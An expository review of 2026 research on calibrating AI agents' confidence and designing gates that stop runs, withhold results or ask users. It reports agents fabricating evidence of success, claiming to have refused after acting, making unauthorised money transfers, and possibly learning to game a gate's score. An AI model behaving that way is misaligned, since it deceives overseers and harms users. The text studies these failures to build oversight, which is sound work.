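One agent attempted a task, and a second agent based on the same model estimated the chance that the first would succeed. The second agent could read the code and its version history but couldn't run anything. Before the first agent started, the second had only the task and the existing code. During the work, it also had the record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt to look for bugs before estimating.

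| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate at 25% of steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average estimate at 75% of steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate after ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
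| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

After ordinary review, all three models overestimated their success by 34 to 55 percentage points. They were also poor at telling good patches from bad ones. The 95% confidence intervals for AUROC were 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude, so both results are compatible with chance. The study had 100 tasks, and Gemini succeeded on only 22, so the evidence for overconfidence is much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the models or prompts.

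Estimates made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than those made after it, even though the agent had less information. The difference in AUROC was not statistically significant for any model, and for Gemini it was only 0.02. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the agent reviewing it. In one case, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix needed an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. After reading a tidy patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

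Confidence estimates made during a run were no better for deciding when to abandon it. Confidence fell over time in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, whether or not the run went on to succeed. Claude's fell by an average of 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones. A minimum confidence threshold that ended runs after such a drop would therefore have stopped successful runs at least as readily as failed ones. GPT's calibration error improved from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checks as its estimates fell, but they became no better at predicting which runs would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.53 at both checks. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

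Overconfidence does not seem to come from models favouring their own work. In a smaller comparison with 25 tasks, both models rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19, and both were overconfident about both sets of patches.

### What rescaling can repair

Kaddour and colleagues also rescaled GPT's estimates after ordinary review with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to tasks with known results:

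$$p'=\sigma(as+b)$$

Here $s$ is the original estimate, $p'$ is the corrected one, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The correction reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The 0.01 figure is probably too favourable, since the paper doesn't describe fitting the correction on one set of tasks and testing it on another.

Rescaling confidence estimates doesn't change how they rank patches, so GPT's AUROC stays at 0.58. Suppose the estimates for right and wrong patches follow two bell curves of equal width, just far enough apart to give that AUROC. With a success rate of 35%, calibrated probabilities would fall between about 23% and 48% for 95% of patches. Only about one patch in 70 would reach 50%, and practically none would reach 90%. A gate that requires 90% confidence would therefore be safe, but it would send almost every patch to a person.

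Under the same assumptions, a signal with an AUROC of 0.75 would let through about 0.3% of patches at a 90% threshold, and one with an AUROC of 0.90 would let through about 9.5%. Lowering the threshold lets more patches through, including more wrong ones. To be useful, the gate needs either a signal that ranks patches much better or an agent that succeeds more often.

Without rescaling, the gate would instead accept too many wrong patches. Most of Gemini's estimates were near 100%, but only about 20% of the patches with such estimates were correct. A 90% threshold would accept nearly all of those patches.

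With combined estimates, too, better ranking came with worse calibration. Taking the higher of the estimates made before and after the work gave GPT its best AUROC, 0.68, but also its highest calibration error, 0.44. Taking the lower one reduced the error to 0.32 and left AUROC at 0.57. Since rescaling can correct calibration, taking the higher estimate would be the better starting point for a gate if its AUROC advantage held up on more tasks.

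### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

The bug-finding prompt lowered confidence in all three models. Among failed patches, the share with an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. Whether this helped a gate depends on where the reductions fell:

| Average reduction in the estimate | Right patches | Wrong patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
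| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT lowered its estimates about equally for right and wrong patches, so a developer could have gotten the same benefit by rescaling the original estimates. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for wrong patches, which raised AUROC from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. These differences could be due to chance ($p=0.18$ and $p=0.09$).

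One failed patch shows how the bug-finding prompt can help. The patch added an identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue fetches from its database. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being right. The reviewer with the bug-finding prompt traced the code further, found that a later function would drop the field from the output, and gave it 25%. This extra scrutiny raised the cost of a review from \$0.23 to \$0.52.

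The prompt also made the three models agree less often. Before starting work, they made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right. Most attempts failed, so any general drop in confidence would produce part of that gain in accuracy. As with repeated sampling, agreement between models was weak evidence that they were right.

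### Comparing confidence with a step counter

An agent's confidence estimate may seem to predict success only because long runs tend to fail. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, August 2026), a survey with its own experiments, controls for this by comparing the estimates with a formula that uses only the number of steps taken so far.

Their agents stated two numbers at each step, one for the chance that the current action was right and one for the chance that the whole task would succeed. The researchers also multiplied all the action confidences so far to get a running product. They used 300 HotpotQA questions with a limit of six steps, and simulated household tasks from ALFWorld with a limit of 50. These are the AUROC values over all the steps:

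| Model and task | Success rate | Stated chance of success | Product of action confidences | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

On the household tasks, the step counter predicted success far better than the stated chance of success did for both models. Successful runs tended to finish early, while failed runs continued towards the step limit. Llama's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.293, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so steps with higher stated confidence were more likely to come from failed runs.

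The running product was the best training-free signal. On HotpotQA, its lead over the step counter was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons, but the stated chance's lead was not. The product never rises as a run continues, so it partly reflects the number of steps. That may be why it did well on ALFWorld without beating the counter. Trained trajectory calibrators, covered in the next section, use more evidence from the run, but Lin and colleagues did not test one.

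Averages over a whole run also hid a change in calibration. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's stated chance of success was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. The reported figures imply that its average estimate fell only slightly, from about 49% to about 45%. But only 15 runs reached the sixth step, and 13% of those succeeded, compared with 66% of all runs. The late overconfidence therefore arose mainly because the agent didn't lower its estimate enough when it was running out of steps.

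The problem persisted when Lin and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test with a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 28 August 2026. The newer model got more questions right (71.7%), but its calibration error was about twice as high (0.248 compared with 0.125), and it was overconfident at every step. However, its stated confidence ranked runs significantly better than the step counter, which had an AUROC of 0.495 because the runs were short and similar in length. Whether stated confidence adds anything to the step count therefore depends on the model and the task.

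Lin and colleagues, like Kaddour and colleagues, found that rescaling confidence estimates can improve their calibration without making them better at ranking successful runs above failed ones. On the household tasks, rescaling reduced Llama's calibration error from 0.650 to less than 0.001, but the rescaled estimates were nearly constant and had an AUROC of 0.498, about chance. On HotpotQA, 25 labelled runs were usually enough to improve calibration, but even 200 did not improve the ranking.

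The household tasks also show how early a gate would have to act. ALFWorld includes a planner that calculates the remaining distance to the goal, which let the researchers find the first action that increased it. In runs with such an error, it came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. The agents' average confidence in that action was about 85%, so most thresholds below that would have let it through. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later returned to where it had been before the mistake, but no more than 10% of them succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps spent undoing the mistake.

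### What agents report when they finish

Several studies from July to November 2026 examine a simpler signal, the agent's report that the work is done. They include newer models than the tests of stated probabilities above, but a yes-or-no report can't show whether a model's probabilities have improved.

*Multi-step SWE* (November 2026) tested coding agents that build on their own earlier code, using models as recent as Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro. Failing agents usually stopped because they judged the work complete, and only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time limit. Two Claude models mentioned shortcomings in 68% and 52% of their failed steps. The other models did so in at most 37%, so they gave no warning in most of their failures.

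Agents often stop once their own tests pass, but those tests can be poor evidence that the work is correct. In *FeatureArc* (October 2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a program in stages, 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests, compared with 24.5% of those that ended with the agent's own tests failing. Some of this gap reflects how hard the stages were. When the comparison was limited to stages that had both kinds of run, 52.9% of the runs with passing self-tests and 47.9% of the runs with failing self-tests passed the hidden tests. A five-point difference would hardly change the decision of a well-designed gate.

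This is probably because an agent bases its tests and its code on the same reading of the task. If it misunderstands the task, the tests contain the same mistake and the wrong code passes. In *Multi-step SWE*, agents checked the program against an independent reference more often in successful runs than in failed ones.

Agents can also overlook warnings in their own test output. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (November 2026) examined 300 failed coding requests. In at least 43 of them, the agent's test output included a test that later failed in the final grading, and the last mention of that test still showed a failure. Software could refuse a submission while a relevant test is failing, which would catch these cases without estimating confidence.

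Outside programming, *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (September 2026) tested agents on web tasks with deliberately added obstacles. Four of six text-based agents declared the task complete in at least 99% of runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those had failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message and finished without checking the order's status. Because of the obstacles, these error rates are higher than one would expect on ordinary websites.

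*Failure as a Process* (2026), a July study of command-line coding agents, found that in 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success with fake evidence. The fabrication typically began when the agent could no longer recover, so the final report is least reliable in the runs it is most important for a gate to stop.

### When the decision changes but the belief does not

An agent can also act when its own stated probability gives it little reason to. Pranav Aggarwal tested this in an August 2026 preprint, *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, using questions that nobody can answer reliably in advance, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days.

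The model played an analyst's assistant and had three options. It could answer with a probability, search the web for information up to the present day, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted any answer as a commitment. He used 40 cases, half of which turned out each way, and gave 12 models different amounts of market data:

| Data with the question | Share of responses that gave an answer |
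|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| Full panel of prices and technical indicators | 54.0% |
| Full panel for a different company | 3.5% |

Between the first and third conditions, the models' answer rate rose by 48 percentage points, while the average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. The panel therefore affected whether the models answered much more than how strongly they believed either outcome.

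Calibration can't prevent this, because it concerns only the probability the model states, not how the model acts on it. Someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but can still bet on every toss. Governing the action as well requires a rule that compares the probability with a threshold based on how serious a mistake would be. In Aggarwal's test, the model chose whether to act, and no outside rule enforced such a threshold.

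The stated probabilities were also poor forecasts. For the 257 answers given with the full panel, AUROC was 0.346, meaning that higher probabilities tended to go to events that didn't happen. The models predicted the same direction about 90% of the time, mostly by following recent price trends. The answers are therefore far from independent, and a period in which trends reversed could have produced much of this result.

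In a separate test of whether the panel's content mattered, Aggarwal replaced the figures with ones from an earlier date for the same asset and adjusted them to be consistent with one another. Across 24 market events, the 12 models answered 24.5% of the time with a small panel of real data, 37.6% with a full panel of real data, and 36.8% with a full panel in which every figure was false. The full false panel raised the answer rate almost as much as the full real one, so the appearance of detailed evidence seems to have been enough.

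Other controls rule out some simpler explanations. The models could read the panels, since they were right 99.9% of the time on questions that the data settled, such as whether an indicator was above a given value. They could also recognise the unpredictable questions. When Aggarwal told them to classify each question before acting, they identified 90% of the unpredictable ones and then answered only 0.4% of those. This instruction reduced the answer rate with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of the same length to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%.

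The false panels mainly affected three Claude models. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, answered 4.2% of the time with the small panel, 62.5% with the full real panel and 70.8% when only the technical indicators were false. Four other models never answered with any of these panels, although one mostly gave responses that the software couldn't interpret. Three others answered nearly every time, whatever the data. The averages therefore describe individual models poorly.

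The word "commitment" also overstates how decisive the responses were. With the full panel, only 7.5% of responses gave a probability at least 15 percentage points from 50%. A client who receives an estimate of 54% learns that the model is unsure. The prompt set no penalty for a wrong answer, so the experiment is better evidence that detailed data can make a model stop declining to answer than that it makes a model take large risks.

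In a further test, six open-weight models rated their own predictive advantage on each question, and these ratings separated answerable from unpredictable questions with an AUROC of 0.887. The best threshold on the ratings classified 83.7% of questions correctly, compared with 67.9% for the models' own choices. Aggarwal picked that threshold after seeing the results, which inflates its accuracy. Still, the gap suggests that an outside rule could make better use of the rating than the model does.

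Training can also teach a model to decline, though not reliably. Aggarwal trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 540 made-up cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers. The model then answered none of the 40 original questions but still answered questions that the data settled. But when he required an output format with no room for reasoning, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%. One version trained on slightly fewer cases then gave a probability for every unpredictable question about cryptocurrency and the weather. A developer who relies on such training would need to test it with the exact format used in deployment.

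### Whether agents refrain when they should

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether tool-using agents refrain from acting when they should. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, one task is safe to carry out, and the other differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing instruction, a failed tool or conflicting records. An agent passes a pair only if it does the first task and explicitly refuses or asks for clarification on the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

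The researchers tested 17 models, running each task once per model. To pass a pair, an agent had to complete a task and decline its altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 59.5% and 59.4% of pairs. GPT-5.5 passed 52.5%, and the average was 45.7%. On average, agents completed 80.6% of the tasks they should do but declined only 59.1% of those they should decline. If the two abilities were unrelated, agents would pass about 48% of pairs, which is close to the actual figure. Success on a task therefore did little to predict whether the same agent would decline the altered version.

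The two leading models had very different weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly on 90.5% of the safe tasks and abstained correctly on 65.4% of the others. Claude Opus 4.7 acted correctly on 76.5% and abstained correctly on 79.0%, making it the only model that was better at abstaining than acting. If wrong actions are especially harmful, a developer would prefer Claude Opus 4.7, even though the two models' overall scores are equal.

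On tasks that called for restraint, agents refused about as often when the work involved changes, such as sending an email or deleting a file (63.0%), as when it involved only a report (62.0%). If their threshold for acting depended on how bad a mistake would be, they would refuse clearly more often when the work involved changes, at least where those changes are hard to undo.

Where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures occurred after a tool had already returned the relevant evidence. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In another, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing and then made unauthorised transfers of \$500. In 2.6% of all runs that called for restraint, agents took an action they should have withheld and then claimed to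 have refused. This is uncommon but particularly dangerous, because a person who reads only the final message would believe that the agent had not acted.

In 17.8% of these runs, the agent withheld the action, but Liu and colleagues counted the run as a failure because the agent didn't explicitly refuse or ask for clarification. They generated the tasks automatically, although three human reviewers each judged at least 94% of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed. Since the agents didn't state their confidence, the results can't show whether they acted because they were too sure or because they ignored their doubts.

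## Building a gate for an agent

Agents often fail to hold back when they should, so a developer may prefer to give that decision to separate software. This gate can abandon a run that is likely to fail, withhold a finished result that is likely to be wrong, or make the agent ask the user before it acts. Each decision can go wrong in two ways:

| Decision | Cost of intervening wrongly | Cost of failing to intervene |
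|---|---|---|
| Abandon a run | A task the agent would have completed | Tokens and time spent on a failed run |
| Withhold a result | A correct result that a person has to redo | The harm a wrong result does |
| Ask the user | The user's time | Work based on a wrong guess, or a harmful action |

If the gate abandons runs, the main risk is losing successes, so the developer limits the share of successful runs that it stops. For a gate that withholds results, the developer limits the error rate among the results that get through. Asking the user usually takes little time. If a question takes two minutes and a wrong guess wastes an hour, the agent should ask whenever its chance of guessing wrong is above one in 30.

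### Abandoning runs that are likely to fail

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a gate after each of an agent's first six rounds. In each round, the agent takes an action and reads the result. A linear probe uses the model's activations at the last token of the action to estimate the chance that the whole run will fail. If the estimate is above that round's threshold, the software ends the run.

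A successful run has to pass every gate, so the losses can add up. If two gates each let through 98% of successful runs, together they let through 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore set a target for recall, the share of successful runs that pass all six gates.

To meet the target, the software tries six recall levels for each gate, from 85% to 100%. For each level, it finds the lowest threshold that passes enough of the successful calibration runs, with a safety margin for chance. It then simulates all 46,656 combinations on other tasks, keeps those with recall at least two points above the target, and picks the one that saves the most tokens. This way, the gates can be strict in rounds where the probe predicts well and inactive in the others.

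The researchers tested this cascade of gates on TextCraft, a text game about crafting items from recipes, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They used three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and 800 runs for each combination of model and task set. The table shows the share of generated tokens saved:

| Task set and model | Six gates, 90% recall | Best single gate, 90% recall | Six gates, 95% recall |
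|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 40.1% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 29.9% | 26.8% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 2.8% | 13.6% |

Giving up 10% of successes to save 60.2% of tokens yields about 2.3 times as many successes per token. If the saving is 24.7%, it yields only 1.2 times as many. The trade makes sense for a developer who has other tasks to spend the tokens on, but not for one who needs each task done.

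For Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, the probe had an AUROC of 0.86 after one round. Each probe compares only runs that have reached the same round, so the number of steps can't explain this result. Task difficulty might explain it, since the researchers ran each of 100 TextCraft tasks eight times. If the probe mainly recognises tasks that are too hard for the model, the gate would probably abandon retries of those tasks as well.

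The method needs access to activations. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, with a 95% target, the activation probe saved 41.6% of tokens. A version that used only token probabilities, lengths and error messages saved 9.9%.

The gates can miss their recall target. Average recall was within 2.4 points of the target in every setting, but in a separate test on TextCraft, up to 4 of 20 random splits fell below it. For a formal guarantee, the developer has to freeze the gates and test them on new runs. Ruan and colleagues calculate that certifying 98% recall with 95% assurance takes at least 149 successful runs, and that number is enough only if the gates stop none of them. A gate that saves tokens will usually stop some successful runs. With 200 successful runs, the developer can certify 95% recall if the gates stop no more than four. The calculation also assumes independent runs, so eight attempts at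 one task provide less evidence than attempts at eight different tasks.

The cascade saved few tokens where successes were rare. On ALFWorld's household tasks, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 106 of 477 attempts, and the cascade saved 2.4% of tokens at the 95% target. Most gates stayed inactive because there were so few successes to calibrate on, which is safer than relying on poorly calibrated gates.

A developer also has to recover the cost of collecting labelled runs. If that cost is $C_{\text{data}}$, an average run costs $\bar C$, the gate saves a share $s$ and monitoring costs $C_{\text{mon}}$ per run, the gate pays for itself after

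$$N=\frac{C_{\text{data}}}{s\bar C-C_{\text{mon}}}$$

runs. If the developer collects 800 runs, saves 20% and spends 2% of a run's cost on monitoring, this comes to about 4,400 runs. Ruan and colleagues measured savings in tokens, not in time or money, so the real figure could be higher.

### Withholding a finished result

Sentinel, the October 2026 system from Song and colleagues, decides whether to release an agent's answers to questions about a hospital database. One small text classifier reads the record of the run and estimates whether the database can answer the question. A second estimates whether the agent's answer is right.

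Another model combines the second estimate with ten measurements of the run. Four come from token probabilities and entropy. Three are the number of steps, the share of queries that returned nothing, and the share that caused errors. The remaining three cover references to tables or columns that don't exist, links between tables that the database's structure doesn't support, and values in the final query that appear in neither the question nor any earlier result.

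Song and colleagues rescaled the combined estimate on 2,160 questions and tested it on about 2,100 others. Following Chow's rule, the gate releases an answer if its estimated chance of being right is at least 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9, for penalties of 1, 4 and 9. A right answer or a correct refusal scores 1, and withholding an answer to an answerable question scores 0. These are the average scores per question, without and with the gate:

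| Agent | Penalty 1 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.08 → +0.24 | −1.08 → +0.02 | −3.02 → +0.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.02 → +0.21 | −1.34 → +0.08 | −3.53 → +0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | −0.46 → +0.10 | −2.43 → +0.03 | −5.72 → +0.03 |
| Refusing every question | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |

At a penalty of 1, the gate cut the share of questions GPT-4o answered from 84% to 55%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 54% to 69%. Per 100 questions, the gate withheld about 22 wrong answers and 7 right ones.

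At the higher penalties, the gated agents score about the same as refusing every question, because few or no answers pass. Only three of GPT-4o's test questions had an estimate above 0.9. The rise from −3.02 to +0.03 shows that the gate can detect when an agent isn't reliable enough for the stakes, but the gate doesn't make the agent useful there.

The gain at a penalty of 1 depends on how strictly the researchers scored the answers. They used a language model to accept answers that were correct but in a different form, and its labels differed from those of human raters on 26% of a sample of the harder cases. Under exact matching, GPT-4o's lead over refusing every question falls from 0.21 to 0.03. That comparison puts the gate at some disadvantage, because its thresholds were set using the more lenient labels.

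Part of the signal is available before the agent starts. For GPT-4o, the correctness classifier had an AUROC of 0.705 from the question alone and 0.762 at delivery. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the AUROC rose more, from 0.742 to 0.920, because its failures leave more visible traces, such as query errors. Song and colleagues warn that this signal may fade as agents improve and their failures become harder to see.

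### Moving a calibrator to new tasks

Song and colleagues trained Sentinel's classifiers separately for each agent, on about 6,200 questions. A calibrator that worked on new tasks without retraining would save much of that effort. Zhang, Xiong and Wu tested one in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (January 2026). It computes 48 features from the probabilities of all the tokens an agent generates. These features measure how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its level at the first and last steps, and the length of the run. Logistic regression then estimates the chance of success from the features, and one version drops those that contribute little.

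On GPQA, this reduced version had an ECE of 0.102 and an AUROC of 0.706, compared with 0.454 and 0.593 for the agent's stated confidence.

The researchers then trained the reduced version on one set of questions and applied it to others. The table compares it with a calibrator trained directly on the new set:

| Trained on → used on | ECE, transferred | ECE, direct | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, direct |
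|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro → StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro → Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

Transfer worked well between SimpleQA and HotpotQA, which both require looking up facts. On Humanity's Last Exam, the transferred calibrator ranked answers as well as the direct calibrator, but its probabilities were badly wrong. A developer could probably correct them by rescaling on some labelled questions. On GPQA, the ranking also got worse, which rescaling can't fix.

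Zhang and colleagues also trained a general calibrator on seven sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools. Its ECE was better than that of a calibrator trained on GAIA itself (0.118 vs. 0.142), but its AUROC was worse (0.647 vs. 0.686). Its Brier score was 0.245, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always estimating 50%. A general calibrator can therefore reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar tasks, but this one would do little to separate good results from bad ones.

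### Asking before acting

Low confidence can mean that the task is hard or that the request is unclear, and asking the user mainly helps with the second. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents give two numbers at each step. Action confidence is the agent's confidence that its next action will help complete the task. Request uncertainty is 0 if the user has specified everything, 0.5 if the agent would have to guess a preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. The prompt tells the agent to ask for clarification if request uncertainty is 0.5 or higher.

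Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks in WebShop and ALFWorld, then tested five models on about 100 tasks per setting. To score their decisions to ask questions, he used F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that were needed) and recall (the share of unclear tasks on which the model asked). Averaged over the models, F1 was 0.28 higher than with a single confidence number.

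F1 can flatter an agent that asks too often. With half of the tasks unclear, an agent that always asks gets about 0.67, which most of the tested agents did not beat. The share of correct decisions is more informative here, because always asking gets only about 50%:

| Model | Correct decisions, WebShop | Correct decisions, ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.4% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 56.0% | 63.9% |
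| GLM-4.7 | 72.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.0% | 61.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.9% | 71.6% |

The method worked moderately well on the household tasks, but on the shopping tasks only GLM-4.7 did much better than always asking. The best threshold also varied. On ALFWorld, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88, but at 0.75 GPT-5.1 asked on only 4% of the unclear tasks.

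The confidence scores were often useful for ranking runs, but too high to use as probabilities. GPT-5.1's calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, always because of overconfidence. With the plain single-score prompt, its confidence at the last step had an AUROC of 0.86 on WebShop and 0.85 on ALFWorld. The ranking failed on REAL, a set of simulated websites, where the AUROC was 0.42.

Some high AUROC values reflect only run length. When Matsnev multiplied the step scores on ALFWorld, AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.96. It was still between 0.92 and 0.94 after he replaced the scores with random numbers, because failed runs were longer.

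Asking the model for more numbers may also make it worse at the task. Average success fell from 28.6% with a single confidence score to 27.0% with Matsnev's method. For GPT-5.1 on REAL, it fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev attributes this to the model using its reasoning to judge whether the request is clear. A developer could avoid the problem by assessing the request in a separate call before the agent starts.

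### Spreading an error budget over several turns

An agent that can stop after any of several turns has several chances to stop wrongly. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents MiCP, a method that divides one error budget among the turns. At each turn, the model samples 15 answers and stops if they agree strongly enough. Otherwise, it searches for more information.

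The threshold for turn $t$ comes from calibration questions for which no sample so far contains the right answer. The software lets a share $\alpha_t$ of these questions stop. If $m_t$ is the share of active questions without a right answer at turn $t$, $m$ is the share that never get one, and $\alpha$ is the total budget, the limits must satisfy

$$\sum_t m_t\alpha_t\le m\alpha$$

Suppose the total budget is 10% and 20% of questions never get a correct answer, so the right side is $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$. If 50%, 30% and 20% of active questions lack a correct answer at three successive checks, the developer could set the limits to 1%, 2% and 4.5%, since $0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.045 = 0.02$. The software tries many such divisions and picks the one that best balances early stops and correct answers.

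MiCP returns a set of answers, not a single one. The set is meant to include the right answer if the model has sampled it, and the option "Can't Answer" if it has not. In tests on five question datasets, the returned sets met the target in nearly all cases. With Qwen3.5-9B, MiCP reduced the average number of turns on HotpotQA from 3 to 2.56, but the average set held almost 11 answers. A person could look through such a set, but an agent that has to take one action can't use it directly.

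The guarantee assumes calibration questions and new questions are exchangeable, meaning they come from the same process and their order doesn't matter. This is plausible when the model searches Wikipedia, because a search doesn't change the articles. But a coding agent changes the files it will read next, so one early edit can affect every later test result. Steps within a run are therefore not exchangeable, though whole runs on separate tasks may be.

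The gate can also change what the agent sees. If it only ends runs, the developer can replay old runs to see where it would have ended them. But if it rejects a change and the agent tries again, the old runs don't show what happens next. As with repeated sampling, each retry also gives wrong work another chance to pass. The developer therefore has to calibrate on complete runs with the gate on, including all the retries it allows.

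### A gate for a coding agent

This illustrative design, which has not been tested, is for an agent that fixes bugs and adds features in a company's software. As in the earlier software example, a bad change costs nine times what a good one saves, so the threshold is 90%.

A separate model checks the request for missing details before the agent starts. If a user asks the agent to "remove inactive accounts", the agent has to ask what counts as inactive and whether to delete the accounts or hide them.

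Once the agent is working, the gate relies on the record of the run rather than the agent's claim that it has finished. The record includes failed commands, the number of steps and any edits to the tests. After the last edit, the gate runs the relevant tests itself and rejects the change if any fail. If they pass, it combines the record with an estimate from a reviewing model that looks for bugs. A developer who runs the model directly can add an activation probe. The combined score is worth computing only if it predicts success better than the number of steps.

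The labelled runs used to set the gate's threshold should come from the same model, prompt and tools as the deployed agent. Their labels should come from hidden tests or human review, because the agent's own tests may share its mistakes. The developer splits the runs into three parts, keeping all runs of the same task together, and uses the first to train the score, the second to choose the thresholds and the third to test the frozen gate. The third part should contain only one run per task.

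If the gate accepts 20% of the changes in that part, the developer needs 1,000 tasks to get 200 accepted changes. With a 10% error limit, at most 12 of those 200 can be bad, as in the earlier 200-question example. To limit how often the gate abandons runs that would have succeeded, the developer also has to let every calibration run finish. Without enough data for that, it's safer to leave abandonment off and use a fixed step limit.

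**Which actions need an outside check.** Some actions should wait for outside approval however high the confidence is:

- deleting data or overwriting shared version history
- changing a live database, access rights or passwords
- publishing software, sending messages outside the company or spending money
- changing the gate, its tests or its logs

A mistake in any of these actions could do far more harm than the action does good, and few developers have enough labelled runs to verify an error rate of 1% or less. The system's permissions should therefore prevent the agent from carrying out these actions without a check, such as approval by a person or a trial on a copy of the database. Edits in a separate copy of the code need no approval because the developer can discard them.

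**What to monitor after release.** Users may report bad changes that the gate accepted, but nobody sees the successes it prevented, so the developer should let a random 5% of the runs marked for abandonment continue to the end. People should also review random samples of accepted and withheld changes. If they find at least 16 bad changes among 100 accepted ones, the error rate is probably above 10%, because a 10% rate would produce 16 or more only 4% of the time.

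The developer should also track how often the gate abandons, withholds and asks. A sudden change may mean that the tasks or the agent's behaviour have changed. After any update to the model, prompt or tools, the old thresholds no longer have a guarantee, so the developer has to test the gate on new labelled runs. Song and colleagues warn that an agent trained with the gate's score as a reward may learn to look confident instead of being right.
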